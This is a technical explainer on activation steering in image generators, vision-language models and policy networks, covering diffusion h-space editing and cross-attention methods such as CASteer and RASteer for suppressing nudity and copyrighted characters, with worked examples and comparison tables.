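# Steering image generators, vision-language models and reinforcement-learning policies

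## What is steering, and which kinds of model are meant here?

Activation steering changes how a trained neural network behaves by editing its activations while it runs. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives according to weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the intermediate layers compute, and they vary with the input. Steering edits some of the activations but leaves the weights unchanged, so turning it off restores the original model.

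Most work on steering concerns language models, the text-only systems behind chatbots. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists tone, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal among the behaviours that researchers have shifted this way. But researchers can apply the same procedure to any network whose activations they can read and overwrite, including image generators, models that take in pictures along with text, game-playing agents and robot controllers.

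### The basic operation

Call the activation at one layer h. It is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, so one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A steering vector v is a fixed list of the same length, and the most common form of steering simply adds it:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A larger α pushes h further along v, and a negative α pushes it the opposite way. The later layers process h' as they would have processed h. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) uses this formula on models that process images, with a v of 4,096 numbers. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the same formula for language models.

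The vector is usually a difference of means. A researcher runs examples with and without some property through the network, averages each set's activations at the same layer, and subtracts one average from the other. In a language model, this produces a candidate vector for every layer and text position, and the final vector is one of these candidates, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes.

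Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the property is smiling. Two people supply a pair of photographs each:

| | Smiling | Not smiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | (4, 3) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Person B | (6, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Average | (5, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is v = (2, 1). The two people give rather different vectors, and averaging them cancels part of what is specific to each person. Suppose a third person, who is not smiling, produces the activation h = (2, 4). With α = 1 the steered activation is (2, 4) + (2, 1) = (4, 5), and with α = 2 it is (6, 6). With α = 10 it is (22, 14), which is far from anything in the table. An activation unlike any that the model produces in normal use is called out-of-distribution. Training did not prepare the later layers for such an activation, so the output may be nonsense.

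The dot product of an activation with v, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, measures how much "smile" the activation contains. The average smiling photograph scores 5×2 + 2×1 = 12, and the average unsmiling one scores 7. Steering at α = 1 raises the third person's score from 8 to 13.

Projection removal uses this score to take a property out. It subtracts from h only the part that points along v:

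h' = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

A broad smile at (5, 5) scores 15, and v scores 5 against itself, so the formula subtracts 3v = (6, 3) and leaves (−1, 2), which scores zero. Plain steering with α = −1 would have left (3, 4), which still scores 10. Removal can overshoot a neutral expression, because zero is not necessarily the neutral score. In this example the average unsmiling face scores 7, so removal leaves every face, smiling or not, well below that.

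A gate can limit that damage by determining, for each input or location, whether and how strongly to steer. If the gate opens only above a score of 10, steering edits the broad smile and leaves the third person's face unchanged. Gates can also vary the strength of steering gradually. *GAPS* (2026) describes language-model methods that compute a number between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word) and multiply the steering by it.

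### Why a direction can carry a meaning

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space and that moving along this direction strengthens or weakens the concept whatever else the input contains. The best-known example comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model learns for each word. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

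*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers three reasons why training might produce such an arrangement. First, a neuron that compares its input with a pattern of weights fires more strongly the better the match, so its output is already a quantity along a line. Second, a layer begins with a weighted sum, which can pick out a property stored along a direction in one step, whereas a property stored in a curved form would take several layers to recover. Third, directions may let a network apply what it learned from some inputs to very different ones. These reasons suggest that directions should be common, but they allow for many exceptions.

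*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects a number of exceptions to the hypothesis. Some language models, for instance, store the days of the week around a circle, where no single straight direction means "later". Such cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature has a direction, but steering needs only the weak version, that some features do. Results also depend on how researchers define the property. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when separating the current player's pieces from the opponent's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right. Researchers have to test whether a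 usable direction exists for each model, layer and property.

A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed that small trained networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Pushing an activation along one direction can therefore also move it slightly along others. Ostermann and colleagues list the resulting side effects among the open problems of steering.

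A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has a direction, which can serve as a steering vector once someone has worked out what the feature represents.

### Arithmetic on faces

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) extended the arithmetic that Mikolov's group had done with words to images. It used an early kind of image model in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers, Z, into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. After training on about 350,000 cropped faces, the researchers picked out generated faces that showed a given visual concept, averaged their Z lists, and added and subtracted the averages.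 Subtracting the average for a neutral woman from that for a smiling woman, then adding the average for a neutral man, gave a list that the generator turned into a smiling man.

Using a single face per concept gave unstable results, but averaging the vectors for three faces made them consistent. The same arithmetic on raw pixels produced a noisy overlap of faces because the features did not line up. The researchers also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding varying amounts of it to random faces changed their pose.

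This edits the generator's input, since Z is the noise fed in at the start, but the same paper also edits activations directly. Radford and colleagues drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 generated bedrooms, then fitted a simple classifier to predict from a late layer's activations whether a location showed a window. They switched off the 200 feature maps (grids of activations, each responding to one pattern across the image) that the classifier counted as evidence for a window. New bedrooms then mostly had no windows, some had doors or mirrors in their place, and image quality fell somewhat. This is an early example of concept suppression, which means keeping a chosen object, style or kind of content out of generated images.

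A year later, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, applied the full method, including the difference of means and h + αv, to photographs. To add a moustache, for example, they averaged a ready-made image classifier's activations over 100 photographs of men with a moustache and over 100 without, then added the difference to the activations of a new face. Because a classifier doesn't generate images, they then searched for pixels that would produce activations as close as possible to the edited ones. In a blind comparison over six such changes, online workers preferred the results to those of a purpose-built generative network by 12 to 1. The ratio ranged from 4.6 to 1 for ageing to 38 to 1 for glasses. The first method in Ostermann and colleagues' account of difference-based steering in language models dates from 2023.

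Upchurch and colleagues also identified the main hazard of the method, which is that the vector can capture other differences between the two sets of photographs. If the men with moustaches happen to be older than the men without, the vector will add age as well as a moustache. To guard against this, they drew both sets from the photographs that most resembled the face they wanted to edit.

Their argument that a single vector should suffice is weaker than their results. They argued that a network can learn to separate faces with moustaches from faces without them by a flat boundary, so moving along one line should carry a face from one side to the other. But crossing the boundary does not ensure that the activation lands where faces with moustaches lie. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the general point that a classifier's success in separating a concept's classes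 does not guarantee a consistent direction for changing them. The evidence for the moustache vector came from human judges, so each new vector needs its own test.

### Image generators, vision-language models and policies

Generative adversarial networks have since lost ground to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise a little at a time. In the account that Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, give, training takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with random noise n:

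x_t = √(a_t) x₀ + √(1 − a_t) n

As the step number t rises, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives the noisy image and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeats a denoising step, in which the network predicts the noise and the program removes part of it. This complicates steering, because the same layer runs again at every step, on an input that gradually changes from noise to a picture. A researcher therefore has to decide at which steps to add v, and whether the same v works for all of them.

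Many diffusion models use a network called a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image to a coarse grid with many numbers per cell, its second half expands the grid back to full size, and skip connections carry detail directly from the first half to the second. The activations at the narrow middle, taken over all denoising steps, form the h-space. Haas and colleagues added a smile to a face by vector arithmetic in this space.

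Many U-Nets take in a text prompt through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. At each cross-attention layer, the model computes weights over those vectors for every region of the image and adds the weighted mixture to that region's activations, so a region where a dog is forming can draw mainly on the word "dog". Some newer generators, such as Flux, use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. It cuts the image into patches and passes one vector per patch through a long stack of blocks, all of the same width, so there is no narrow middle to target with steering. Flux also processes the prompt's tokens and the image patches in the same attention layers, so it has no separate cross-attention layers for the text.

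A vision-language model is a language model that also receives images. In the usual design, which Shi and colleagues describe, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a connector converts these into the format of the language model's own tokens. The language decoder then processes image and text tokens as a single sequence and produces its answer one token at a time. Since the decoder is an ordinary language model, steering methods for text models apply to it almost unchanged. The added image components give a new choice of where to steer, either inside the image encoder or inside the decoder. Within the decoder, one can steer at every token or, as Shi and colleagues do, only at the image tokens.

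A policy network takes an observation, such as a frame from a video game or a robot's camera, and outputs a probability for each available action. The program carries out one of these actions, and the next observation follows. During training, the network acts through many episodes, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected a policy network with 3.5 million weights by editing its activations. A network like theirs processes no text, so the contrasting examples for a steering vector have to be contrasting situations. Some robot policies do process language, such as vision-language-action models, which are built from vision-language models and output movements.

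### Prompting, fine-tuning and guidance

Steering is one of several ways to change a finished model, and Ostermann and colleagues sort them by what they alter. Prompting alters the input. Fine-tuning alters the weights through further training, and the change stays until someone retrains the model or restores an old copy. Steering alters the activations during a run, so it can be removed at once and its strength can vary from one input to the next. Some steering methods involve a kind of training (Shi and colleagues find v by optimisation), but the model's weights stay frozen. Ostermann and colleagues say that steering is precise, needs few resources and is easy to reverse, but offers weaker guarantees about behaviour overall. They advocate the technique, and they base their ratings on earlier studies rather than new experiments that compare the methods directly. A maze-playing network has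 no prompt, so the comparison with prompting doesn't apply to it.

Diffusion models have another control, classifier-free guidance, which on paper looks much like steering. At each denoising step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the gap between the two predictions:

ε = ε_empty + w (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

Setting w above 1 ties the image more closely to the prompt. Like steering, guidance adds a scaled difference, but this difference is between two final outputs of the model. The program recomputes it at every step for the image in progress, which requires a second prediction. A steering vector is computed ahead of time from other examples and added at a layer inside the network. Both methods can be used together. If a researcher adds the steering vector v only to the pass with the prompt, guidance multiplies its effect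 on the prediction by w. If v has the same effect on both passes, that effect cancels out of the difference and counts only once.

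## Where in a diffusion model can attributes such as a smile be edited?

*Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2023) edits attributes such as a smile at the bottleneck, the narrow middle of the diffusion model's U-Net, and calls the activations there h-space. In a generative adversarial network, arithmetic on the input noise can add a smile to a face, but editing the random noise that a diffusion model starts from tends to distort the image or change something unintended.

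The experiments used DDIM, a deterministic way of running a diffusion model. Because DDIM adds no fresh randomness, the same starting noise always produces the same image, and running the process in reverse finds the noise that reproduces a given photograph almost exactly. To edit a real photograph, one recovers its noise and then generates the picture again with a change made during generation.

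### Why shifting the predicted noise does so little

At step t the U-Net receives the noisy image x_t and predicts the noise ε in it. DDIM then computes the next, slightly cleaner image as the sum of two terms:

x_{t−1} = √(a_{t−1}) P_t + D_t

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) ε) / √(a_t)

D_t = √(1 − a_{t−1}) ε

P_t is the predicted clean image, found by taking the formula that mixes a clean image with noise and solving for the clean image. This prediction is poor early in the process, so the program doesn't jump straight to it. D_t points back to the noisy image and restores as much noise as an image at step t−1 should contain.

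An edit that adds a shift to ε at every step barely changes x_{t−1} if the noise level changes little from one step to the next, because ε appears in both terms with opposite signs. For example, if a_t = 0.5 and a_{t−1} = 0.505, raising ε by 1 lowers the first term by 0.711 and raises the second by 0.704, so x_{t−1} moves by only 0.007. Kwon and colleagues state the general result as a theorem.

The paper's solution, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), uses the shifted noise in P_t and the original noise in D_t. In the example, x_{t−1} then moves by the full 0.711, about 100 times as far as before.

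### Learning a smile from a text description

Asyrp still needs a shift that produces a smile. Kwon and colleagues obtained one from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, whose training places a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. Subtracting CLIP's vector for "face" from its vector for "smiling face" gives a change in text, ΔT. Subtracting its vector for the original predicted image from its vector for the edited one gives a change in image, ΔI. Training adjusts the shift to reduce

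1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

which reaches zero when the picture changes in the same direction as the description. A second term penalises differences between the edited and original pictures, to protect everything other than the smile.

The researchers first learned a shift of the predicted noise this way. It added the attribute to the image they had trained it on, but distorted other images. They therefore shifted the bottleneck activation h_t instead, and let the rest of the U-Net compute the noise prediction from the shifted activation. In their models, the bottleneck is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers per cell, and no skip connection feeds into it directly.

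They also trained shifts at the other layers. Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the image. The layers just before and after the bottleneck gave the desired changes but were difficult to tune, and later layers produced severe artefacts. The comparison used training images and relied on visual judgement, but the pattern is clear enough to support the choice of the bottleneck.

In the final method, a small network computes the shift Δh_t from h_t and the step number. Δh_t is not strictly a steering vector, because it depends on the image. Training the small network takes 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, while the diffusion model stays frozen. The method applies the shift only in the early steps, when the overall content of the image forms. It uses roughly the first half of 1,000 steps for a smile and the first two thirds for a self-portrait in the style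 of Frida Kahlo.

### The evidence for h-space

Kwon and colleagues claim that the same shift in h-space has the same effect on different images. When they optimised a shift to make one face smile, it made other faces smile too. Averaging the shifts from 20 images gave almost identical results, and this average is a steering vector in the usual sense.

They also report that larger multiples of the shift produced stronger edits, such as broader smiles. Negative multiples removed smiles, although training had used only positive ones. Shifts can also be combined. Adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" made a face both younger and sadder.

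The last claim is that the shift stays nearly constant across the denoising steps. Replacing the separate shifts with their average over all edited steps gave similar pictures for attributes common in the training data, apart from slight differences in details such as hair. The differences were larger for changes far from the training data, such as turning a person into a Neanderthal. The shifts also moved further from the average as denoising went on. The shift is therefore only approximately constant, and it is closest to constant in the early steps, which matter most for a smile. These results do not establish whether one vector can serve all steps in newer models.

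Nearly all of this evidence is example images. The main quantitative test compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, an earlier method that fine-tunes the whole diffusion model for each attribute. Eighty participants saw 40 sets of images, each with an original and the two methods' edits, and chose the better edit. The table shows how often they chose Asyrp.

| Images | Quality | Natural attribute change | Overall |
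|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, familiar attributes (smiling, sad) | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Faces, unfamiliar styles (Pixar, Neanderthal) | 72% | 60% | 63% |
| Churches | 73% | 72% | 77% |

Asyrp won in every category, but its widest margin, for smiling and sad faces, needs some caution. DiffusionCLIP's developers had published no models for those edits, so Kwon and colleagues trained them themselves. For the other two rows they used the official models, and the margins were much smaller. DiffusionCLIP did better on an automatic measure of how well an edit preserves the layout of a face, scoring 90% against Asyrp's 77% for the Pixar style. Kwon and colleagues reply that some edits should change the layout. That is reasonable for a smile, but the two methods were only about two points apart on that edit.

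### Finding directions without text

CLIP can supply a direction only for an attribute that someone describes. Haas and colleagues found h-space directions in three other ways, two of which need no labels.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most after that, and so on. Haas and colleagues generated many random faces, recorded the bottleneck activations at every step, and computed the principal components separately for each step. Several of the leading components changed the head's pose, apparent gender, age or smile. The analysis used no attribute labels, so a person had to inspect the results and name the attributes.

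To test whether any push of this size would change a face in some nameable way, Haas and colleagues compared the top two components with random directions of the same length. The components changed pose and gender, whereas random directions made only minor changes at the same strength and quickly degraded the image at higher strengths. This control is important because a realistic result is weak evidence that a direction has a meaning. Kwon and colleagues had found that random noise in h-space as large as a smile shift left faces realistic, and that tripling it produced varied but still realistic changes. However, Haas and colleagues reported only example images for this comparison, without a count over many faces.

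Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, got worse results from principal components in h-space. The components changed expression, head rotation and age, but with severe distortion or with several attributes changing together. Park and colleagues were presenting a competing method and used a different face model. Neither group measured how often a component gives a clean edit, so the technique's reliability remains unclear.

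Principal components also tend to miss small, local changes such as closed eyes. To find these, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how much each number in the predicted noise changes in response to a small change in each number in h_t. Its leading singular vector is the small change to h_t, of a given length, that changes the prediction most. For a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, the full table would have more than 6 billion entries, so their program computes the leading singular vectors without building it. The program starts with random vectors and repeatedly multiplies them by the Jacobian and its transpose, using automatic differentiation, until they converge.

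The resulting directions opened or closed the eyes or mouth, or raised the eyebrows. Each came from a single face but had a similar effect on others. A user can also mark a region, such as the mouth, and ask for the directions that change it most.

Such a direction can still change other parts of the face, because nothing in the calculation penalises that. Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, measured this on 5,000 photographs of faces by dividing the change outside the target region by the change inside it. For a smile, the ratio was 4.3 for both Asyrp and their own implementation of the Jacobian method without a marked region. Marking the region reduced it to 3.6. They then separated the directions that affect several regions from those specific to one, and using only the specific ones reduced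 it to 2.7. A ratio above 1 is not in itself a failure, because the area outside the mouth is much larger than the mouth, but even the best of these edits changed the image outside its target region.

Directions learned without labels can also be meaningless. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a set of directions together with a second network, which was trained to predict from the images before and after an edit which direction had been used and how strongly. On handwritten digits, the directions at first turned every digit into some fixed, meaningless pattern that the second network could easily recognise. Zhang and colleagues had to add a discriminator, as in a generative adversarial network, to prevent this.

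### Labels from a classifier, and entangled attributes

The third method in Haas and colleagues' paper is the difference of means. They generated faces, scored them for 40 attributes with an existing classifier, and selected the highest- and lowest-scoring faces for each attribute. Subtracting one group's average h-space activation from the other's gave directions for glasses, age, gender, smiling and other attributes. Finding a smile direction in h-space took only a few labelled examples, while finding a comparable one in the starting noise took more than 200.

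These directions had the flaw that Upchurch's group had warned about with moustaches: the glasses vector, for example, also added age. Haas and colleagues corrected for this with projection removal, applied here to the steering vector instead of the activation, so that the glasses vector lost the part of it that points along the age vector. The same idea works for several unwanted attributes at once. To test it, they edited 100 random faces in ten separate runs and used CLIP to score how much each attribute changed. Two of the five directions they tested show both the benefit and the cost:

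| Direction | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, after projection | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, after projection | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The original glasses vector changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. Projection removed most of its effect on age and gender. Glasses then became the largest effect, but only narrowly, because the effect on hats more than doubled. The corrected age vector lost a fifth of its effect on age and still added glasses. Making two vectors perpendicular therefore reduces entanglement but doesn't guarantee that they affect the picture independently. The scores also depend on CLIP, which may itself associate glasses with age.

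### What the cancellation theorem implies

Haas and colleagues did all this without the asymmetric step. They changed h_t and used the resulting noise prediction in both terms of the sampling equation, where the shift should nearly cancel. The edits worked anyway, and Kouzelis and colleagues edited real photographs in the same way. Collecting everything in the equation that involves ε shows why:

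x_{t−1} = √(a_{t−1}/a_t) x_t − c_t ε

c_t = √(a_{t−1}(1 − a_t)/a_t) − √(1 − a_{t−1})

In the earlier example, c_t is 0.007. It multiplies the network's whole prediction, not just the shift. Contributions this small must add up over a full run, because they are all the network uses to turn noise into a face.

The theorem therefore limits a shift's effect in one step, but not its total effect over hundreds of steps. Suppose ε is too high by 1 throughout the steps in which a_t rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The small changes then add up to about 0.5 in the finished image, even if the later predictions stay the same. In practice the later predictions also change, because each later step starts from an image that the edit has already altered.

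Kwon and colleagues checked their theorem by adding random noise to the prediction in both terms, and the final image looked the same. But random noise is a poor substitute for a smile vector, because noise that differs from step to step largely averages out, while a steady push in one direction accumulates.

Haas and colleagues compared edits made with and without Asyrp, the asymmetric step in Kwon and colleagues' method. Asyrp amplified the edits, but adjusting the steering strength gave very similar results without it. Leaving Asyrp out also halves the computation, because it runs the U-Net twice at each step, once with the shift and once without. The choice of layer was therefore the essential part of the method, and Asyrp was optional.

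### Limits and successors

The clearest results in h-space come from models that generate a single kind of image, especially centred and aligned faces. When Haas and colleagues applied their unsupervised methods to models that generate churches and bedrooms, the directions they found changed the images but were harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues also edited images from a model trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object. However, a single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different representations, so they had to collect similar images before learning a direction.

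In Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model with a U-Net, Park and colleagues found fewer usable directions than in the face models, and each shared direction worked only for images from the same prompt. Their method uses h-space to choose the direction but edits the noisy image, so this is only indirect evidence about steering h-space itself. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) did learn concept vectors, such as one for "female", in Stable Diffusion's semantic latent space, and used them to make its output fairer and safer.

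H-space captures only part of an image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces and kept the starting noise fixed, features such as gender were swapped but the backgrounds stayed the same. The skip connections bypass the bottleneck, which fits Kwon and colleagues' observation that their edits rarely affect the overall style or objects at the edge of the picture.

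Research on h-space continues, mostly for editing faces and other existing images. *FLUID* (2025), for example, uses it to disguise people's identities in photographs. In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise adding a vector to the activation because this usually changes the activation's length. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 to an activation of length 10 gives a length of about 11.2. In a U-Net, the size of the bottleneck activation normally varies with the size of the activations in the skip connections, and they argue that breaking this link causes visible artefacts. Their method instead rotates the activation towards the desired attribute, which keeps its length the same.

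Other later methods do not use h-space. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) derives editing directions from the weights of the self-attention layers, through which the regions of an image exchange information, so it does not need to sample large numbers of images. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) treats h-space as an early stage of activation steering, developed mainly for editing one given image, and also mentions text-to-image methods that manipulate cross-attention. The larger change was in the generators themselves, with the arrival of diffusion transformers, which *DCEdit* (2025) describes as a new generation of text-to-image models. These have no h-space, and methods such as *SHIFT* (2026) instead steer activations in the transformer blocks of Flux.

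## How does steering keep a concept out of generated images?

Concept suppression has to keep a concept out of every image a model produces, even when the prompt asks for it, and should leave images that wouldn't have contained the concept unchanged. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) does this by steering the outputs of the cross-attention layers, through which the text prompt influences each region of the image.

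They chose these layers because the prompt mostly determines what a picture shows. When they steered other parts of the network, the images came out completely out-of-distribution. They also prove that, for small changes, editing cross-attention outputs can achieve everything that editing the prompt's vectors can, and more whenever the outputs contain more numbers than those vectors do. The proof compares the best possible edits of each kind, so experiments are still needed to show whether a particular steering vector works well.

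### Building the vectors

The vectors come from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). Gaintseva and colleagues used 50 pairs for a cartoon character and 210 for nudity, and generated both images in a pair from the same starting noise. At each denoising step, every cross-attention layer produces one activation per image patch. The program averages these activations over all patches and pairs, takes the difference between the means with and without the concept, and scales it to length 1.

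This produces a separate vector for every layer and step. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the main test model, has 16 cross-attention layers and ran for 50 steps, so each concept needs 800 vectors. Averaging over patches discards where Snoopy appeared, but this does no harm because the program compares the vector with each patch separately during generation.

### Measuring how much of the concept is there

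Plain steering subtracts the same amount, αs, from every patch's activation c, where s is the concept's vector. But no single α suits every case, because a prompt for "a furious man" calls for more anger than one for "an angry man", and most patches in an image may contain none of the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues used a CLIP similarity score to measure how closely images matched the word "Snoopy". The score was 78.5 without steering, and fixed steering reduced it only to 76.3 at α = 1 and 72.7 at α = 2. At α = 2, a fixed nudity vector already badly degraded ordinary images. Their FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real photographs, rose from 14 to 55.

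CASteer therefore sets the strength from the dot product s · c, which measures how much of the concept a patch contains. In a picture of Snoopy, the dot product was high on the patches that formed Snoopy, and in pictures of Pikachu or a dog it was low everywhere. The rule becomes:

c' = c − β(s · c)s

The paper's printed formula for s divides the difference of means by its squared length. The formulas and example here use a unit vector instead, because s · c equals the length of a projection only if s has length 1.

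With β = 1, this removes the projection of c onto s. The default, β = 2, subtracts twice as much, which reverses the component along s. This is a reflection, so it leaves the length of c unchanged. Sun and colleagues later attributed the artefacts in h-space edits to changes in length.

Reversal causes a problem for patches with a negative score, since it would push them towards the concept. CASteer prevents this by clipping, which replaces the strength with zero whenever it is negative:

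c' = c − max(β(s · c), 0)s

Clipping determines whether steering changes each patch. Suppose s = (0.6, 0.8) and an image has three patches, only one of which contains Snoopy. The table gives each patch's score, s · c, before and after steering.

| Patch | Activation | Score before | Fixed α = 10 | β = 1, clipped | β = 2, unclipped | β = 2, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | (10, 5) | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
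| Grass | (7, −4) | 1 | −9 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sky | (2, −4) | −2 | −12 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

For the Snoopy patch, the default rule subtracts 20s = (12, 16) and leaves (−2, −11), whose length is still about 11.2. A fixed α of 10 also removes Snoopy, but it changes the grass and sky just as much. Without clipping, the reflection adds a little Snoopy to the sky.

Experiments on SANA, a newer image generator, are consistent with this. Without clipping, a detector found 9 nude body parts at β = 2 and 21 at β = 4. With clipping, it found 2 at both values. Stable Diffusion 1.4 tolerated less steering, and its FID on ordinary captions rose to 20 at β = 3 even with clipping.

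### Results against fine-tuning and weight editing

The main test used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, often without naming the inappropriate content. A detector called NudeNet counted exposed body parts in the generated images. Gaintseva and colleagues compared CASteer with many methods that change the model's weights, four of which appear below. UCE computes new cross-attention weights from a formula, ESD-u fine-tunes the U-Net, MACE combines both approaches, and AdvUnlearn fine-tunes against prompts designed to bring the concept back. The middle column leaves out feet, bellies and armpits, which made up more than half of the body parts detected in the original model's images.

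| Method | All exposed parts | Chest, genitals and buttocks only | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 646 | 304 | 14.0 |
| UCE | 182 | 62 | 14.1 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 33 | 15.1 |
| MACE | 109 | 34 | 13.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | 17.2 |
| CASteer, clipped | 7 | 7 | 13.0 |

CASteer has the lowest total, but AdvUnlearn did better on the parts that matter most. However, AdvUnlearn also reduced image quality. Its CLIP score for matching ordinary captions fell from 31.3 to 28.1, while CASteer's was 31.1.

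Counts like these depend on the set-up. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran CASteer and seven other methods through the same pipeline and found 24 exposed parts for CASteer, down from 612 without steering. CASteer still did best among these methods, with the next best at 83, but the comparison did not include AdvUnlearn. The count for SAeUron, which uses sparse-autoencoder features, was 372, compared with 18 in the CASteer paper.

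Broad categories of harm were harder to suppress. For these, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for seven kinds of content, including hate, violence and self-harm. A classifier flagged 48.9% of the original model's images as inappropriate, compared with 25.6% of those steered with CASteer. It flagged 27.0% of images from the best fine-tuned model, so CASteer was competitive with fine-tuning.

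CASteer suppressed Snoopy about as well as DoCo, a training-based method, but changed images of Mickey Mouse much more. CASteer reduced the Snoopy score from 78.5 to 48.5, and DoCo reduced it to 49.1. The FID between each method's Mickey images and the original model's was 90 for CASteer and 31 for DoCo. However, DoCo often failed when the prompt described a character without naming it, and it produced more nudity than the original model.

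The number of steered layers also matters, since steering any single layer had almost no effect. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, steering only the last 36 layers removed Van Gogh's style but left much more of Snoopy, which suggests that the late layers affect texture more than objects.

### Protecting related concepts

CASteer edits every patch with a positive score, and related concepts often score above zero. Wu and colleagues found that it edited 65% of the activations from concepts they wanted to keep and missed 21% of those from the target. When they erased Sonic the Hedgehog, images of Snoopy showed an ordinary dog instead. Raising the threshold would leave more of the kept concepts unedited but miss more of the target.

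The trouble comes from the steering vector, because the difference between pictures with and without Snoopy includes whatever Snoopy has in common with other characters, perhaps a general cartoon look. Wu and colleagues' method, RASteer, removes most of this shared component before steering. It computes steering vectors for the concepts to keep, then splits the target's vector s into a shared part, which is a linear combination of those vectors, and a remainder perpendicular to them. If the shared part has squared length o, RASteer subtracts a fraction 1 − o of that part from s and scales the result back to length 1.

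Suppose s = (0.6, 0.8) and the only concept to keep has the vector (1, 0). The shared part is (0.6, 0), so o = 0.36 and RASteer removes 64% of the shared part. That leaves (0.216, 0.8), or about (0.26, 0.97) after scaling to length 1. For an activation of (10, 0), which belongs entirely to the kept concept, the score falls from 6 with the old vector to 2.6 with the new one.

Removing the shared part completely would bring that score to zero. Wu and colleagues tried this and found that Snoopy could remain recognisable, because some of the Snoopy concept lies in the shared part. Their rule therefore removes a smaller fraction where the overlap is large, and calculates the overlap separately for each layer and step.

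The next table shows the effect of erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping Mickey and two other characters. SPM trains a small add-on to the model, and RECE repeatedly edits the cross-attention weights. The last column gives the FID between each method's Mickey images and the original model's.

| Method | Snoopy images still recognised | Mickey images recognised | Change in Mickey images |
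|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0 |
| SPM | 77.5% | 98.8% | 36 |
| RECE | 46.2% | 99.6% | 92 |
| CASteer | 35.0% | 94.6% | 180 |
| RASteer | 10.8% | 99.6% | 82 |

RASteer improved on CASteer both at removing the target style and at preserving others. With Van Gogh as the target, it improved only preservation. Both methods left about a third of the images recognisable as Van Gogh, but the change in Picasso images fell from 200 with CASteer to 79 with RASteer. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, RASteer removed Van Gogh more thoroughly than CASteer but altered images in the three other artists' styles slightly more.

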